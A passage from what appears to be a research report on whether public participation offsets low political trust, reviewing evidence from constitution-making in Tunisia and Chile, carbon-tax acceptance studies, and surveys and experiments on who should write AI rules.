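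There are also reasons to think that participation really did more in Tunisia than in Uganda. Maboudi's *Reconstituting Tunisia* compared more than 2,500 citizen proposals with the final draft and found that the draft included 43% of them. The drafters might have written many of those provisions anyway, but Tunisians who looked for their own proposals had a fair chance of finding them. Most political groups also accepted the text, so fewer leaders told their followers that the process was a fraud. In Egypt, according to *Constitutions, Civil Society, and Democratization in the Arab World*, even more people took part but had less effect on the constitution, and there were boycotts and mass protests just before the 2012 referendum on it.

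Tunisia was not a low-trust society in this brief period, at least in attitudes toward its government. In *Tunisia's Democratic Success Builds Cautious Optimism and Heightened Expectations*, the International Republican Institute, an American non-profit, reported that 74% of Tunisians were satisfied with their new government and 62% with the constitution. Maboudi and Nadi also surveyed Tunisians soon after the constitution's adoption, whereas Moehler surveyed Ugandans more than five years after the adoption of theirs, when they had had time to be disappointed.

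Tunisians were disappointed too. Elected leaders often governed much as the old regime had, and public services stayed slow and inadequate, according to JURIST's *Tunisia Dispatch* (2022). In 2022 President Kais Saied appointed a commission to write a constitution to replace the participatory one of 2014, and put it to a referendum. TIMEP (2022), a research institute on the Middle East, published an analysis that accuses him of using citizen consultation to justify increasingly autocratic rule.

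### Chile

Chile's attempt is closer to what a distrusted government might hope to achieve. In 2019, a rise in metro fares set off mass protests against political elites. The parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the dictator Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution. A year later, 78% voted to replace it. By a similar margin, voters chose a fully elected convention over one that included members of Congress. The rules guaranteed equal numbers of men and women and reserved seats for indigenous people. Independents won 103 of the 155 seats.

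In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the convention's draft. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez point out in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda* that about 96% of referendums on replacing a constitution succeed, so the defeat was very unusual.

Voting had become compulsory in the meantime, and turnout rose from 51% to 86%. Good Authority (2022), a political science website, argues that this brought in less interested voters, who tend to prefer the status quo. But the new voters cannot be the whole explanation, because the draft got fewer votes than the idea of a new constitution had, even though far more people voted. About 5.8 million people voted for a new constitution in 2020, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Chile's constitutional process*. In 2022, some 13 million people voted and 38% of them, about 4.9 million, approved the draft.

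Researchers disagree about whether voters rejected the text or the people behind it. To find out, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez ran an experiment within a national face-to-face survey during the campaign. Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary constitutions and chose one from each pair. The constitutions varied at random in four features, including the structure of parliament, the state's role in pensions and whether Chile should be "plurinational" (made up of several nations, including indigenous ones). People on the left tended to prefer the features of the real draft. Everyone else was mostly indifferent, which would be surprising if the text had put them off.

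Disapproval of the drafting process and of President Gabriel Boric's government influenced votes more than the literature on referendums would predict. The text itself may also have mattered. The experiment left out some controversial provisions, such as a right to abortion, and people who disliked the text may have come to disapprove of the convention that wrote it. The most common reasons voters gave for rejecting the text were a poor opinion of the convention's members and plurinationality, according to Dissent's *The Referendum in Chile*.

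Trust in the convention fell as scandals emerged and people came to see its work as too polarising, Good Authority reports. In 2020 the convention had looked like a good example of compensating for distrust, because it gave people who had lost faith in politicians a body made up largely of outsiders. By 2022 many of those people had lost faith in its members as well. A new body can start with more trust than parliament has, but its members can lose that trust through their own conduct, especially during a year of public argument. Representation was not enough to win support either, since most voters in indigenous areas appear to have opposed the draft, according to *Indigenous Voices and Votes*, even though indigenous people had reserved seats in the convention and the draft offered them rights.

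### The experiments in six countries

Hirschl and Hudson avoided self-selection by assigning people at random to take part in writing an imaginary constitution. They ran two experiments in 2021 and contacted people twice in each. Everyone first read a draft from an elected assembly that was asking the public for comments, and later read a revised version. The main outcome was support for the constitution, measured by combining answers to questions such as whether people should follow it even if they disagreed with it.

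In one experiment, researchers recruited 3,425 people in Switzerland, Ireland, Australia and the United Kingdom, of whom 1,150 gave usable answers in the second round. The experiment used five short constitutional articles, on the right to life, free expression, taxes, term limits and the powers of an ombudsperson. Three groups voted on how to change each article, for example whether to make the right to life more or less restrictive on abortion. One got every change it had asked for, another got the opposite every time, and the third got a random mixture. A fourth group did not vote but read that the assembly had studied the public's comments carefully. The comparison group neither voted nor read this statement.

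None of this raised support. Support was lower than in the comparison group by 0.11 points among people who got everything they wanted, 0.08 among those who got nothing and 0.18 among those who got a mixture, on a scale where one point is about one standard deviation. The margin of error is about 0.19 for each, so all three differences could be due to chance. The estimates are also too close together to support Hirschl and Hudson's suggestion that a mixture makes the losses more noticeable, though the idea is plausible and partial adoption also lowered ratings in the Belgian experiment.

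This is weaker evidence against participation than it appears. Every group, including the comparison group, could comment, and 85% of respondents did, so the experiment mostly tested whether voting adds anything to commenting. People who got all the changes they had asked for were also no more likely to say that the constitution included their views. Many had probably forgotten what they asked for, or cared little about an imaginary constitution.

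The other experiment used a full constitution of 7,926 words, adapted from a draft that Iceland had crowdsourced in 2011. Of the 2,552 people recruited in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia, 1,299 returned three weeks later. One group commented on the draft. Another did not comment but later read a detailed account of a fair process, in which tens of thousands of people had written in, staff had sorted their comments by theme, and the assembly had considered them carefully. A third group commented and later read the account. Everyone then saw the same revised text, whose small changes had nothing to do with the comments.

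The table shows each group's support relative to people who neither commented nor read the account, on a similar scale.

| Sample | Commented | Read about a fair process | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower readers in all four countries | −0.07 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| United Kingdom | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| United States | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| Canada | +0.38 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Australia | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.22 |

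Only two of these figures are statistically significant by the usual standard: the gain of 0.25 among slower readers who read about the fair process, and the loss of 0.25 among Americans who commented. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that taking part has little effect in itself, but that the appearance of a fair process can raise support whether or not anyone's comment changes the text.

The first conclusion is reasonably secure for this kind of brief exercise. The second depends on 467 slower readers, who spent at least ten minutes on the second survey. It makes sense to exclude people who rushed through a long constitution, but the account of the fair process was also long, so the ten-minute rule may have kept different kinds of people in different groups. The country figures include everyone. Weighted by precision, the average effect of reading about a fair process is about 0.07, give or take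 0.14, so it could easily be zero.

The results for the group that did both also count against the second conclusion. If signs of fairness raise support, they should have raised it among people who had commented too, but support barely rose even among the slower readers in that group. Perhaps people who had written a comment looked for it in the revised text and did not find it. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

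### Whether signs of fairness work where trust is low

Hirschl and Hudson did not test whether trust changed the effect, and all six countries are prosperous democracies. The closest evidence is the contrast between Canada and the United States. In the more recent surveys described earlier, Canadians were far more likely than Americans to trust their national government. Commenting apparently raised support in Canada and lowered it in the United States, and the gap of 0.63 is unlikely to be due to chance. Reading about a fair process had no measurable effect on Americans. Hirschl and Hudson wonder whether cynicism after the disputed 2020 election was responsible. These results fit the idea that distrustful people discount a procedure, but the two countries differ in many ways besides trust.

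The experiment also made it unusually easy to believe the process was fair, because the researchers described a careful assembly and nobody contradicted them. In Uganda, people heard about the process from leaders who were fighting over it. In Chile, a survey experiment with 1,204 people during the campaign found that describing the draft as extreme and divisive increased opposition, while describing it as reasonable and consensual did not increase support, according to Good Authority. If the same is true of descriptions of the process, critics in a divided society will reduce support more than the organiser's own account can raise it.

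The most uncomfortable implication of Hirschl and Hudson's result is that, if appearance matters more than influence, an organiser can gain support by collecting comments, publishing a table of themes, thanking everyone and changing nothing. Perceived legitimacy would then rise with no improvement in the rules. The account in the experiment did not claim that the assembly had adopted any suggestions. Distrust gives some protection against this, because opponents will check whether the comments changed anything. It also makes things harder for an honest organiser, whose table of themes looks the same as a dishonest one's.

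Moehler recommends that leaders reach some agreement before involving the public, so that no major group has reason to denounce the process. This would probably have helped in Uganda, but it leaves the public with less to decide. Hirschl and Hudson go further and suggest that elected representatives could often provide a fair process on their own. They mention the constitutions that Japan and West Germany adopted after the Second World War, with heavy foreign involvement and no public participation. Both now have wide support, which suggests that decades of good government can do more to build support for a constitution than the process used to write it.

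## Trust and the acceptance of costly policies

A fuel tax is in some ways a harder test of public acceptance than a new constitution. Households start paying as soon as it takes effect, while the benefits depend on what the government and other people do afterwards. In France, a modest rise in fuel taxes set off the Yellow Vest protests in autumn 2018. Researchers have also studied the role of trust more closely for carbon and fuel taxes than for most other policies.

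### What a taxpayer has to believe

People deciding whether to support a fuel tax have to judge whether the government will keep its promises, such as a promise to refund the money. They also have to judge whether others will do their part, because one driver's sacrifice achieves very little if everyone else carries on as before. The tax helps with this by charging everybody who buys fuel, but people may still suspect that large companies will get exemptions.

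Both judgements fit into a simple sum:

expected net benefit = p × refund + q × environmental benefit − tax

Here p is the probability the person assigns to the refund arriving, and q is the probability they assign to the policy working. Suppose the tax costs a household €40 a month and the government promises to pay back €50. Ignoring any environmental benefit, a person who is 95% sure of the refund expects to gain €7.50 a month, while a person who thinks the chance is 50% expects to lose €15. Without the refund, both would expect to lose €40. The promise therefore raises the expected payoff for both, but by nearly twice as much for the trusting person.

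### Concern about the climate and support for taxes

Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of 23 European countries by Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin, who used data from the European Social Survey. Three quarters of Europeans believed that climate change was real and dangerous, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Concern about climate change was associated with support for these taxes mainly where political trust was high. If that relationship is causal, a distrusted government will gain little support for the taxes by convincing more people that climate change is dangerous.

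The study has an advantage over the experiments on citizens' assemblies because it compares trusting and distrustful countries as well as individuals. But its results are correlations. Countries with high political trust also tend to be richer and to have more honest officials, and people who hate paying fuel tax may come to distrust the government that collects it. European surveys also link support for these taxes to social trust, though that link is generally weaker and appears in fewer countries.

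Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 people in four European countries about 16 climate policies, including taxes, bans, regulations and subsidies. They argue that people support a policy according to what they think it will cost them overall, and that trust affects this estimate. In Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025), Fairbrother says that people with low political trust are more likely to overestimate the costs. This would help explain why taxes were the least popular policies. The word "overestimate" may be a little unfair to some of them, since people who have seen earlier promises broken have reason not to count on a promised refund.

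Research on climate policy also suggests that beliefs about a policy matter more than knowledge of the problem. Across 89 datasets from 33 countries, covering 119,465 people, support for climate taxes and laws was most strongly associated with the belief that they were fair and effective. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support, and demographic characteristics were almost unrelated to it. In this literature, fairness usually means how fairly costs are shared, rather than how fairly decisions are made. Public participation could improve both kinds of fairness, but only if the public's answers can change who pays.

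An experiment in Germany casts doubt on the importance of trust. In *Political trust and climate policy choice*, Devine, Stoker and Jennings (2023) randomly varied the cost, uncertainty and implementation of imaginary climate policies. People with little political trust responded to these features in much the same way as more trusting people. This contradicted the study's preregistered prediction that distrustful people would be especially averse to policies that were costly, uncertain or run by the government.

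Trust could still affect overall support, because distrustful people could dislike every climate policy more while ranking them as everyone else does. But the finding is harder to reconcile with the argument about perceived costs, which implies that distrust should reduce support most for expensive policies. This may be because the experiment told people what each policy would cost. If distrust works mainly by making people suspect hidden costs, it will matter less once they have a figure they believe.

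### Earmarks, refunds and outside guarantees

A government can try to reassure people about a tax by promising to spend the revenue on a particular purpose. Fairbrother tested this in *When Will People Pay to Pollute?* (2017), using survey experiments in Britain. Some participants said how willing they would be to pay higher taxes to protect the environment. Others answered versions of the question in which the revenue would be set aside for environmental protection, the taxes would fall on petrol and electricity, or other taxes would be cut.

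Earmarking the revenue did not make people more willing to pay, and naming petrol and electricity made them slightly less willing. Promising cuts in other taxes raised willingness sharply, but political distrust appeared to undermine much of this gain. The sum above predicts this, because people who don't believe the government will cut their other taxes see mainly a new tax.

Refunds can also shift a policy's cost from poorer households to richer ones. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) includes experiments on this that Pfeffer ran with Kristinn Már Ársælsson and John Gastil. In 2024 they asked some Americans about a carbon tax that would cost the average consumer about $50 a month, and 52% opposed it. They told others that the tax would benefit low-income households at the expense of high-income ones, and 54% supported it. The two descriptions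 differ in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of a refund. It also depends on people believing that the money will go where the description says.

Explaining how a costly policy works may raise support for it, at least for a while. Bohmann, Felder and colleagues (2026), in *Information, Justice and Public Support for Carbon Tax-and-Dividend Policies*, found that an explanation raised support among Germans whatever the carbon price. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed 2,688 Americans videos that explained a tax with equal refunds, corrected mistaken beliefs about what other people think and do about the climate, or did both. Support rose at first, but the gain faded within several months. The effect of a single news story about a citizens' assembly may fade as quickly. A monthly refund would at least remind people of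 the benefit and give them evidence that the government keeps its word.

Independent oversight and binding commitments look more promising in theory. A law that fixes the refund, or an auditor who reports on where the money goes, could raise p without increasing trust in the minister. Pfeffer cites research suggesting that legislated climate targets and independent advisory bodies partly protect policy from changes of government and reassure investors. The public may react differently from politicians and investors. People would also have to trust the court or the auditor. That is plausible in France, where people trust the civil service far more than the government, but less so where people think the ruling party controls the courts.

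### An assembly's endorsement of a carbon tax

People who don't trust a government's claim that a tax is worth paying might trust fellow citizens who have studied it. To test this, Pfeffer, Ársælsson and Gastil surveyed just over 6,000 Americans between 2021 and 2024. Most read a short text endorsing a carbon tax, which the researchers randomly attributed to a mini-public, the federal government, an environmental group, scientists or no particular source, though not every survey included all of these options.

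In the first two surveys, the tax would cost about $50 a month. About 30% of people who read no endorsement became less favourable to the tax when they learned the cost. An endorsement reduced that share by four percentage points and raised the share who became more favourable by seven. But an endorsement from a mini-public was no more effective than one from the government. In the 2022 survey, the standardised effects were 0.10 for the mini-public, 0.12 for the government, 0.14 for the environmental group and 0.16 for scientists.

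In the 2024 survey, which covered the redistributive tax, endorsements polarised people. With an endorsement, 32% became more favourable and 17% less favourable, compared with 22% and 13% without one. The average effect was close to zero. Scientists were again the most persuasive source, and they were no less persuasive among Republicans than among Democrats.

These results are discouraging for a government that hopes to benefit from an assembly's credibility. Participants rated the government as the least credible source, yet its endorsement was as persuasive as the mini-public's. Pfeffer concludes that the argument probably mattered more than the messenger, at least for a tax that people would have to pay themselves. However, the mini-public was hypothetical, and few Americans know what one is. Pfeffer also measured support for the tax, not acceptance of a decision.

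A real assembly may also avoid the most contentious question. The French climate convention, which met after the Yellow Vest protests, did not propose a carbon tax. Yet climate assemblies generally propose more ambitious policies than governments do. Pfeffer and colleagues compared about 490 recommendations from six Western European climate assemblies with government policy. They judged 67% of the recommendations more ambitious and only one recommendation less ambitious. A government that follows an assembly's advice may therefore have to win acceptance for a costlier policy than it would have chosen alone.

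People seem to want experts involved. Suiter and colleagues cite German research by Kuntze and Fesenfeld finding that a citizens' assembly can raise support for climate policy, especially if it makes its proposals together with an expert panel. In Suiter and colleagues' own five-country experiment, the most successful description of an assembly reduced belief that climate policies are ineffective by only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

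### The carbon-storage experiments

*Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) reports three experiments on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, in which consultation had much larger effects. Few people know enough about this technology to judge it for themselves. Terwel and colleagues argue that people therefore judge the decision-maker, and treat its choice of whom to consult as a clue to whether they can trust it.

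The participants were students at Leiden University in the Netherlands, with 40 in the first experiment, 80 in the second and 83 in the third. They read about a board that would advise the government on whether to use the technology. The first two experiments varied whether the board had heard from environmental groups and industry. In the third, the board always consulted both, and the experiment varied whether it also consulted a sample of the Dutch public. Participants rated their trust in the board and their acceptance of its advice from 1 to 7.

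| Experiment | Whom the board consulted | Trust in the board | Acceptance of its advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Neither group | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1 | Environmental groups and industry | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 2 | Environmental groups only | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Industry only | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | Environmental groups and industry | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 3, informed readers | Both groups, but not the public | 4.2 | 4.7 |
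| 3, informed readers | Both groups and the public | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 3, uninformed readers | Both groups, but not the public | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 3, uninformed readers | Both groups and the public | 5.1 | 5.3 |

In the first experiment, consulting both groups raised acceptance by one point. The effect was the same whether the board recommended or rejected the technology, and whether or not the student liked it. In the second experiment, consulting only one side led to about as little acceptance as consulting no one had in the first. This was true even when the board heard only from environmental groups, which the Dutch public tends to trust more than industry. An organiser who invites only friendly groups may therefore gain nothing, even if those groups are popular.

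The third experiment comes closest to the position of the wider public, because its text told readers that they were not among the people consulted. Consulting the public raised acceptance by 1.0 point among students who had just read about carbon storage, but made no difference among those who had read about the Dutch climate instead. The uninformed students trusted the board either way. Trust was notably low among informed students who learned that the board had left the public out, so consultation seems to have prevented a loss of trust more than it increased trust. Some of the difference may be a reaction to being told outright that the public would get no say, which real governments seldom announce.

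Terwel also tested whether trust explains the effect of consultation on acceptance. In the first experiment, the standardised link between consultation and acceptance fell from 0.39 to 0.22 after controlling for trust in the board, which suggests that consultation increased acceptance partly by increasing trust. However, the researchers randomised consultation but only measured trust, so the link between trust and acceptance is a correlation. Students who tend to agree with authorities could have rated both highly.

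The most important limitation for low-trust societies is that nobody had heard of the board before, so nobody had any reason to distrust it. In van den Bos and colleagues' experiments, having a say mattered most in this situation. Terwel's results show that fair consultation can create trust in a new body, but not that it can do so for a ministry with a long record of ignoring people.

### Varying trust and influence together

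In *Effects of trust and public participation on acceptability of renewable energy projects*, Liu, Bouman and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned both trust and influence. They recruited 91 people at their homes in Groningen, in the Netherlands, and 101 in Zhangjiakou, in China. Participants imagined that an energy company was planning solar panels in their neighbourhood. Half read that past experience had given them high trust in the company, and the other half read that it had given them low trust. Within each half, some read that they and their neighbours could influence only the type and colour of the panels, while others read that they could also influence the number and location.

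Participants then rated how acceptable the project was on a scale from −3 to 3. The table shows approximate averages for the four groups in each city, calculated from the published averages and test statistics assuming equal group sizes.

| | A say over minor decisions | A say over major decisions too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands, low trust | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Netherlands, high trust | 2.4 | 2.4 |
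| China, low trust | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| China, high trust | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Among people with low trust, a say over major decisions raised acceptability by a little over a point in both the Netherlands and China, give or take about half a point. Among people with high trust, it made no difference in the Netherlands and added about half a point in China. Having a say therefore compensated for low trust, as in the first Irish experiment. The gain among low-trust people is about a fifth of the scale, much larger than most effects of reading about an assembly, probably because these participants would have a say themselves.

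However, *The more public influence, the better?*, by Liu, Bouman and colleagues, found in further experiments in both countries that full public control of an energy project did not make it more acceptable than shared influence did. People thought the public lacked the expertise to develop such projects, and they expected better decisions from a panel of experts and citizens together.

The 2019 result offers distrusted institutions only limited encouragement, because its "low trust" groups did not actually distrust the company. Asked afterwards to rate it from −3 to 3, they gave it an average of 0.35 in the Netherlands and 1.01 in China, both above neutral. It is hard to create real distrust with one sentence about an imaginary company. The project was also popular, and participants rated it before anybody had made a decision, so no decision had gone against anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest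 that for more controversial projects, people may need both trust and influence.

### What participation can replace

The solar experiment suggests why participation sometimes makes up for a lack of trust. If residents choose where the panels go, they don't have to trust the company to choose a good place, only to respect their choice. The scenario removed doubt about this by stating as a fact that residents could influence the location. In practice, residents who distrust the company would have only its promise.

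So participation can replace trust in a decision-maker's judgement and motives only if participants believe their answers will count. Nearly all the men interviewed after the Afghan ballots had that belief. The lockdown experiment suggests that when a citizens' body speaks for the public, people also have to trust that body.

Building trust through participation is harder when the policy is a tax with a refund than when it is a site for solar panels or a village road, because every later government has to keep paying the refund. Even if citizens set the rate and design the refund, their participation does little to stop a finance minister who needs the money five years later from withholding it. A law that only a new public vote could change would protect them better, and distrustful people would probably have more reason to take part if such a law were in place before anyone asked for their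 views.

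## Whether the findings carry over to AI rules

The effect of public input seems to depend on how much people trust whoever makes the decision. Governments nearly always set fuel taxes, but AI rules could come from a government, a company or an international body, and people in different countries disagree about which should be in charge.

### Whom people want in charge

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical plans for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms had authority, and whether regulation was national or international.

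| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, may be chance | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
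| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

People cared most about what the rules were for. Across all seven countries, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. None of the plans mentioned public participation, so the experiment shows whom people want in charge but not whether consulting them would make them more willing to accept the rules.

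Countries with similarly low trust in government can differ on who should govern AI. In the surveys described earlier, 27% of Americans and 28% of Brazilians trusted their national government, yet Americans preferred government authority over AI and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technology. They also found that trust in government was unrelated to whether people thought AI needed regulation, so a person who distrusts the government can still want strict rules for AI, even if they don't want the government to write them.

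Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Nearly half had just rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems 10 out of 10. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but someone who distrusted every body on the list would have chosen it too. The list included the US government, private firms and various partnerships, but no citizens' body. Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. Perhaps they did not want any one party to have full control.

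Trust in AI itself follows a different pattern. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by University of Melbourne researchers with the professional services firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. But Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that people in emerging economies were more willing to trust it than people in advanced ones.

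Some emerging economies, including Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, also have low trust in public institutions. Many people there may therefore trust AI more than they trust the officials who would regulate it, though national averages cannot show whether the same people hold both views. Trusting AI to give useful answers is different from trusting the company behind it to set its rules.

If many people distrust their government but trust AI companies, that changes what public input could achieve. In Ireland, an assembly helped people who distrusted the politicians making the decision but had no measurable effect on those who trusted them. For a company's AI rules, trust in the company should take the place of trust in politicians. A Brazilian who is content to let the company decide may therefore gain little from a citizens' assembly, however much they distrust their government. If that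 government organised the assembly, they might see it as interference with a product they like. In Switzerland, where only a tenth of respondents trusted technology companies with AI, participation has more distrust to make up for, but people are also more likely to dismiss a company's consultation as public relations.

People who distrust elites may be unusually willing to take part in AI governance. *Drivers of Citizens' Willingness to Engage in AI Governance* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Hal Xu, who studied about 500 people in each of the United States, Spain and Australia. People with populist attitudes tended to be more willing to engage, but in the United States the well-informed ones were more likely to withdraw. People who were more confident in their knowledge of AI tended to view AI and its governance more favourably, while those who actually knew more tended to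 view them less favourably. An open invitation could therefore attract people who overestimate what they know.

### The nearest direct tests

Nobody appears to have run an experiment in a low-trust country that randomly varied whether the public helped write AI rules and then measured whether people accepted them. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, used AI to consult 181 Americans, recruited online, about workplace policy. Participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then read that all three decisions had gone against them. About half had earlier given an AI interviewer a 45-minute spoken account of their lives and opinions. Separately, about half explored a display of other participants before learning the result. The display showed an AI model's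 estimate of how strongly each person supported the proposal and let users play recordings of people describing relevant experiences.

Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this narrowly missed statistical significance. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but did not measurably raise trust. It also reduced the display's effect on trust by 0.53, leaving a gain of only about 0.18 for people who did both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had given an interview felt more invested and took the loss harder, which would be another instance of the frustration effect. These figures are imprecise because each group had fewer than 50 people.

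The gain in trust is less reassuring because the display gave people a misleading picture of what others thought. The experiment needed every participant to be on the losing side, so the researchers selected which other participants each person saw. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. The researchers had a good scientific reason for this, but a government or company could use the same method to make an unpopular decision look popular.

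One participant who had not seen the display said the process was "rigged". Another, who had seen it, doubted that the vote percentages were real until a recording of their own voice persuaded them that the profiles were genuine. They were, but the researchers had chosen which ones to show. In a country where officials have manipulated elections, more people would probably start out suspicious, and hearing their own voices might not reassure them.

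*Designing for trust* (Leidorf-Tidå and König, 2026) describes an experiment on AI rules themselves, in which representative samples in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden choose between regulatory arrangements that involve different stakeholders. The conference abstract gives no results. Social trust is very high in Sweden and the Netherlands, so comparing them with Lithuania and Romania could begin to show how much a country's general level of trust matters. But the experiment measures which arrangement people expect to regulate AI most effectively, not whether they would accept a rule they dislike.

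An older study compared ways for social media companies to decide which posts to remove. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users four controversial posts, each with a decision to remove or keep it. They attributed the decisions to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. Participants then answered five questions about perceived legitimacy, and the researchers added up the answers to give a score between 5 and 25.

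The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm, although Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to outscore the experts. The jury did not score measurably higher than the algorithm or the contractor. When participants compared all four, 36% called the jury the least impartial, while 8% chose the experts.

Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Each one-point rise in agreement added 1.9 points to perceived legitimacy, more than the difference between experts and the jury. Some of this effect is inevitable because one of the five questions was about satisfaction with how the decision was handled, but the other four gave similar results.

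These findings are a warning to any company that hopes to win people over by saying its users wrote the rules. They are weaker evidence against citizens' assemblies, because the researchers described the jury only briefly and the jury judged single posts rather than writing general rules. People may also want experts to judge misinformation but ordinary citizens to decide what an AI system should do when values conflict.

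Evidence from outside the West is even scarcer. Abiri cites an experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China in which giving controversial policies legal form, including censorship of online speech, made them seem more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair procedure, such as a chance to be heard and respectful treatment, had a larger effect, which suggests that they can make people more willing to accept censorship. But people in China usually tell interviewers that they trust their government, so the experiment does not test a low-trust society.

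### What is different about AI rules

The earlier experiments mostly concern one government's decision about its own population. AI rules often differ in that a company may write them, they may apply in many countries at once, few people read them, and outsiders have trouble checking whether they took effect.

Public input could add more legitimacy to a company's AI rules than to a parliament's decisions, because parliament already has a mandate from voters and the company doesn't. But it could also add less, because a distrustful person is likely to pay more attention to the company's profits and its freedom to change the rules than to an announcement that the public took part.

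The company may also exempt the uses that matter most. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic's 79-page constitution for Claude does not necessarily apply to the models it supplies to the US military. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but it relied on its contract because the constitution did not cover military use. Public input into the constitution would therefore not have settled this dispute.

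The second difference, that one set of rules covers many countries, should weaken the effect. OpenAI's 2025 exercise drew about 1,000 people from 19 countries, roughly a third of them from the United States. If the rest were evenly spread, about 37 came from each of the other countries, so a Kenyan reading about the exercise would share a nationality with about one in 27 participants. In Ireland, a 20-percentage-point surplus of opponents was enough to eliminate the benefit of an assembly. Foreigners are not necessarily opponents, but they are harder to see as "people like me", which is the reason many French respondents gave for wanting assemblies to have a role in lawmaking.

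Each country could hold its own assembly and write its own rules. People would then be more likely to feel represented, but the assemblies might reach incompatible conclusions, and the company would have to choose between them or run different versions of its system. A small, poor country would also have little leverage over a company that ignored its assembly.

The average effect is also smaller because few people read the rules. A company's AI rules will probably have no more readers than Uganda's constitution did, so most people's opinion of the process will depend on who tells them about it.

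But for the minority who do hear about the public input, unfamiliarity could make its effect larger. In van den Bos and colleagues' laboratory experiments, having a say mattered most to people who had no information about whether the authority was trustworthy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the left and right supported regulating AI about equally, so in many countries the parties have probably not yet shaped their supporters' views on AI rules. An assembly may therefore have more influence now than after politicians take sides.

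The difficulty of checking is probably the most serious problem where trust is low. For public advice to matter, the company has to write it into its rules, train the model on those rules, and end up with a model that follows them. Suppose a person thinks each step is 70% likely, given that the previous one has happened. The chance that the advice changed the model's behaviour is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

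or about one in three. In the Belgian transport experiment, consulting people raised acceptance on balance only if full adoption was at least 54% likely. If people respond to their own estimate of whether a company followed public advice as Belgians responded to news about their government, they would need to be about 81% sure of every step before the consultation did any good.

Some AI rules are much easier to check than others. For example, anybody can ask a chatbot to write a speech for a political party and see whether it refuses, but a claimant can't tell whether a benefits system treats a million other people fairly. Organisers who want distrustful people to see that their advice had an effect would do well to ask them about behaviour they can test themselves. To check the other rules, people need an outside inspector they trust, and some low-trust societies may not have one.

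### The case for giving citizens control

Public input might be morally required even if it did nothing for perceived legitimacy. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that a handful of American executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private and without political accountability. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. Polls like this show that many people object to the present course, but they don't show that people want an assembly to set a new one.

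Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist, and Audrey Tang was the founding minister of the Taiwanese ministry that held the 2024 online assembly. They wrote after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI on September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed within hours. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and the American and Chinese governments each worry that the other would get ahead if they slowed down alone.

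Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a situation in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. Let S be the value of a shared slowdown and H the value of racing ahead, and suppose that slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company that thinks its rivals will slow down with probability p should do so too if

p × S > H

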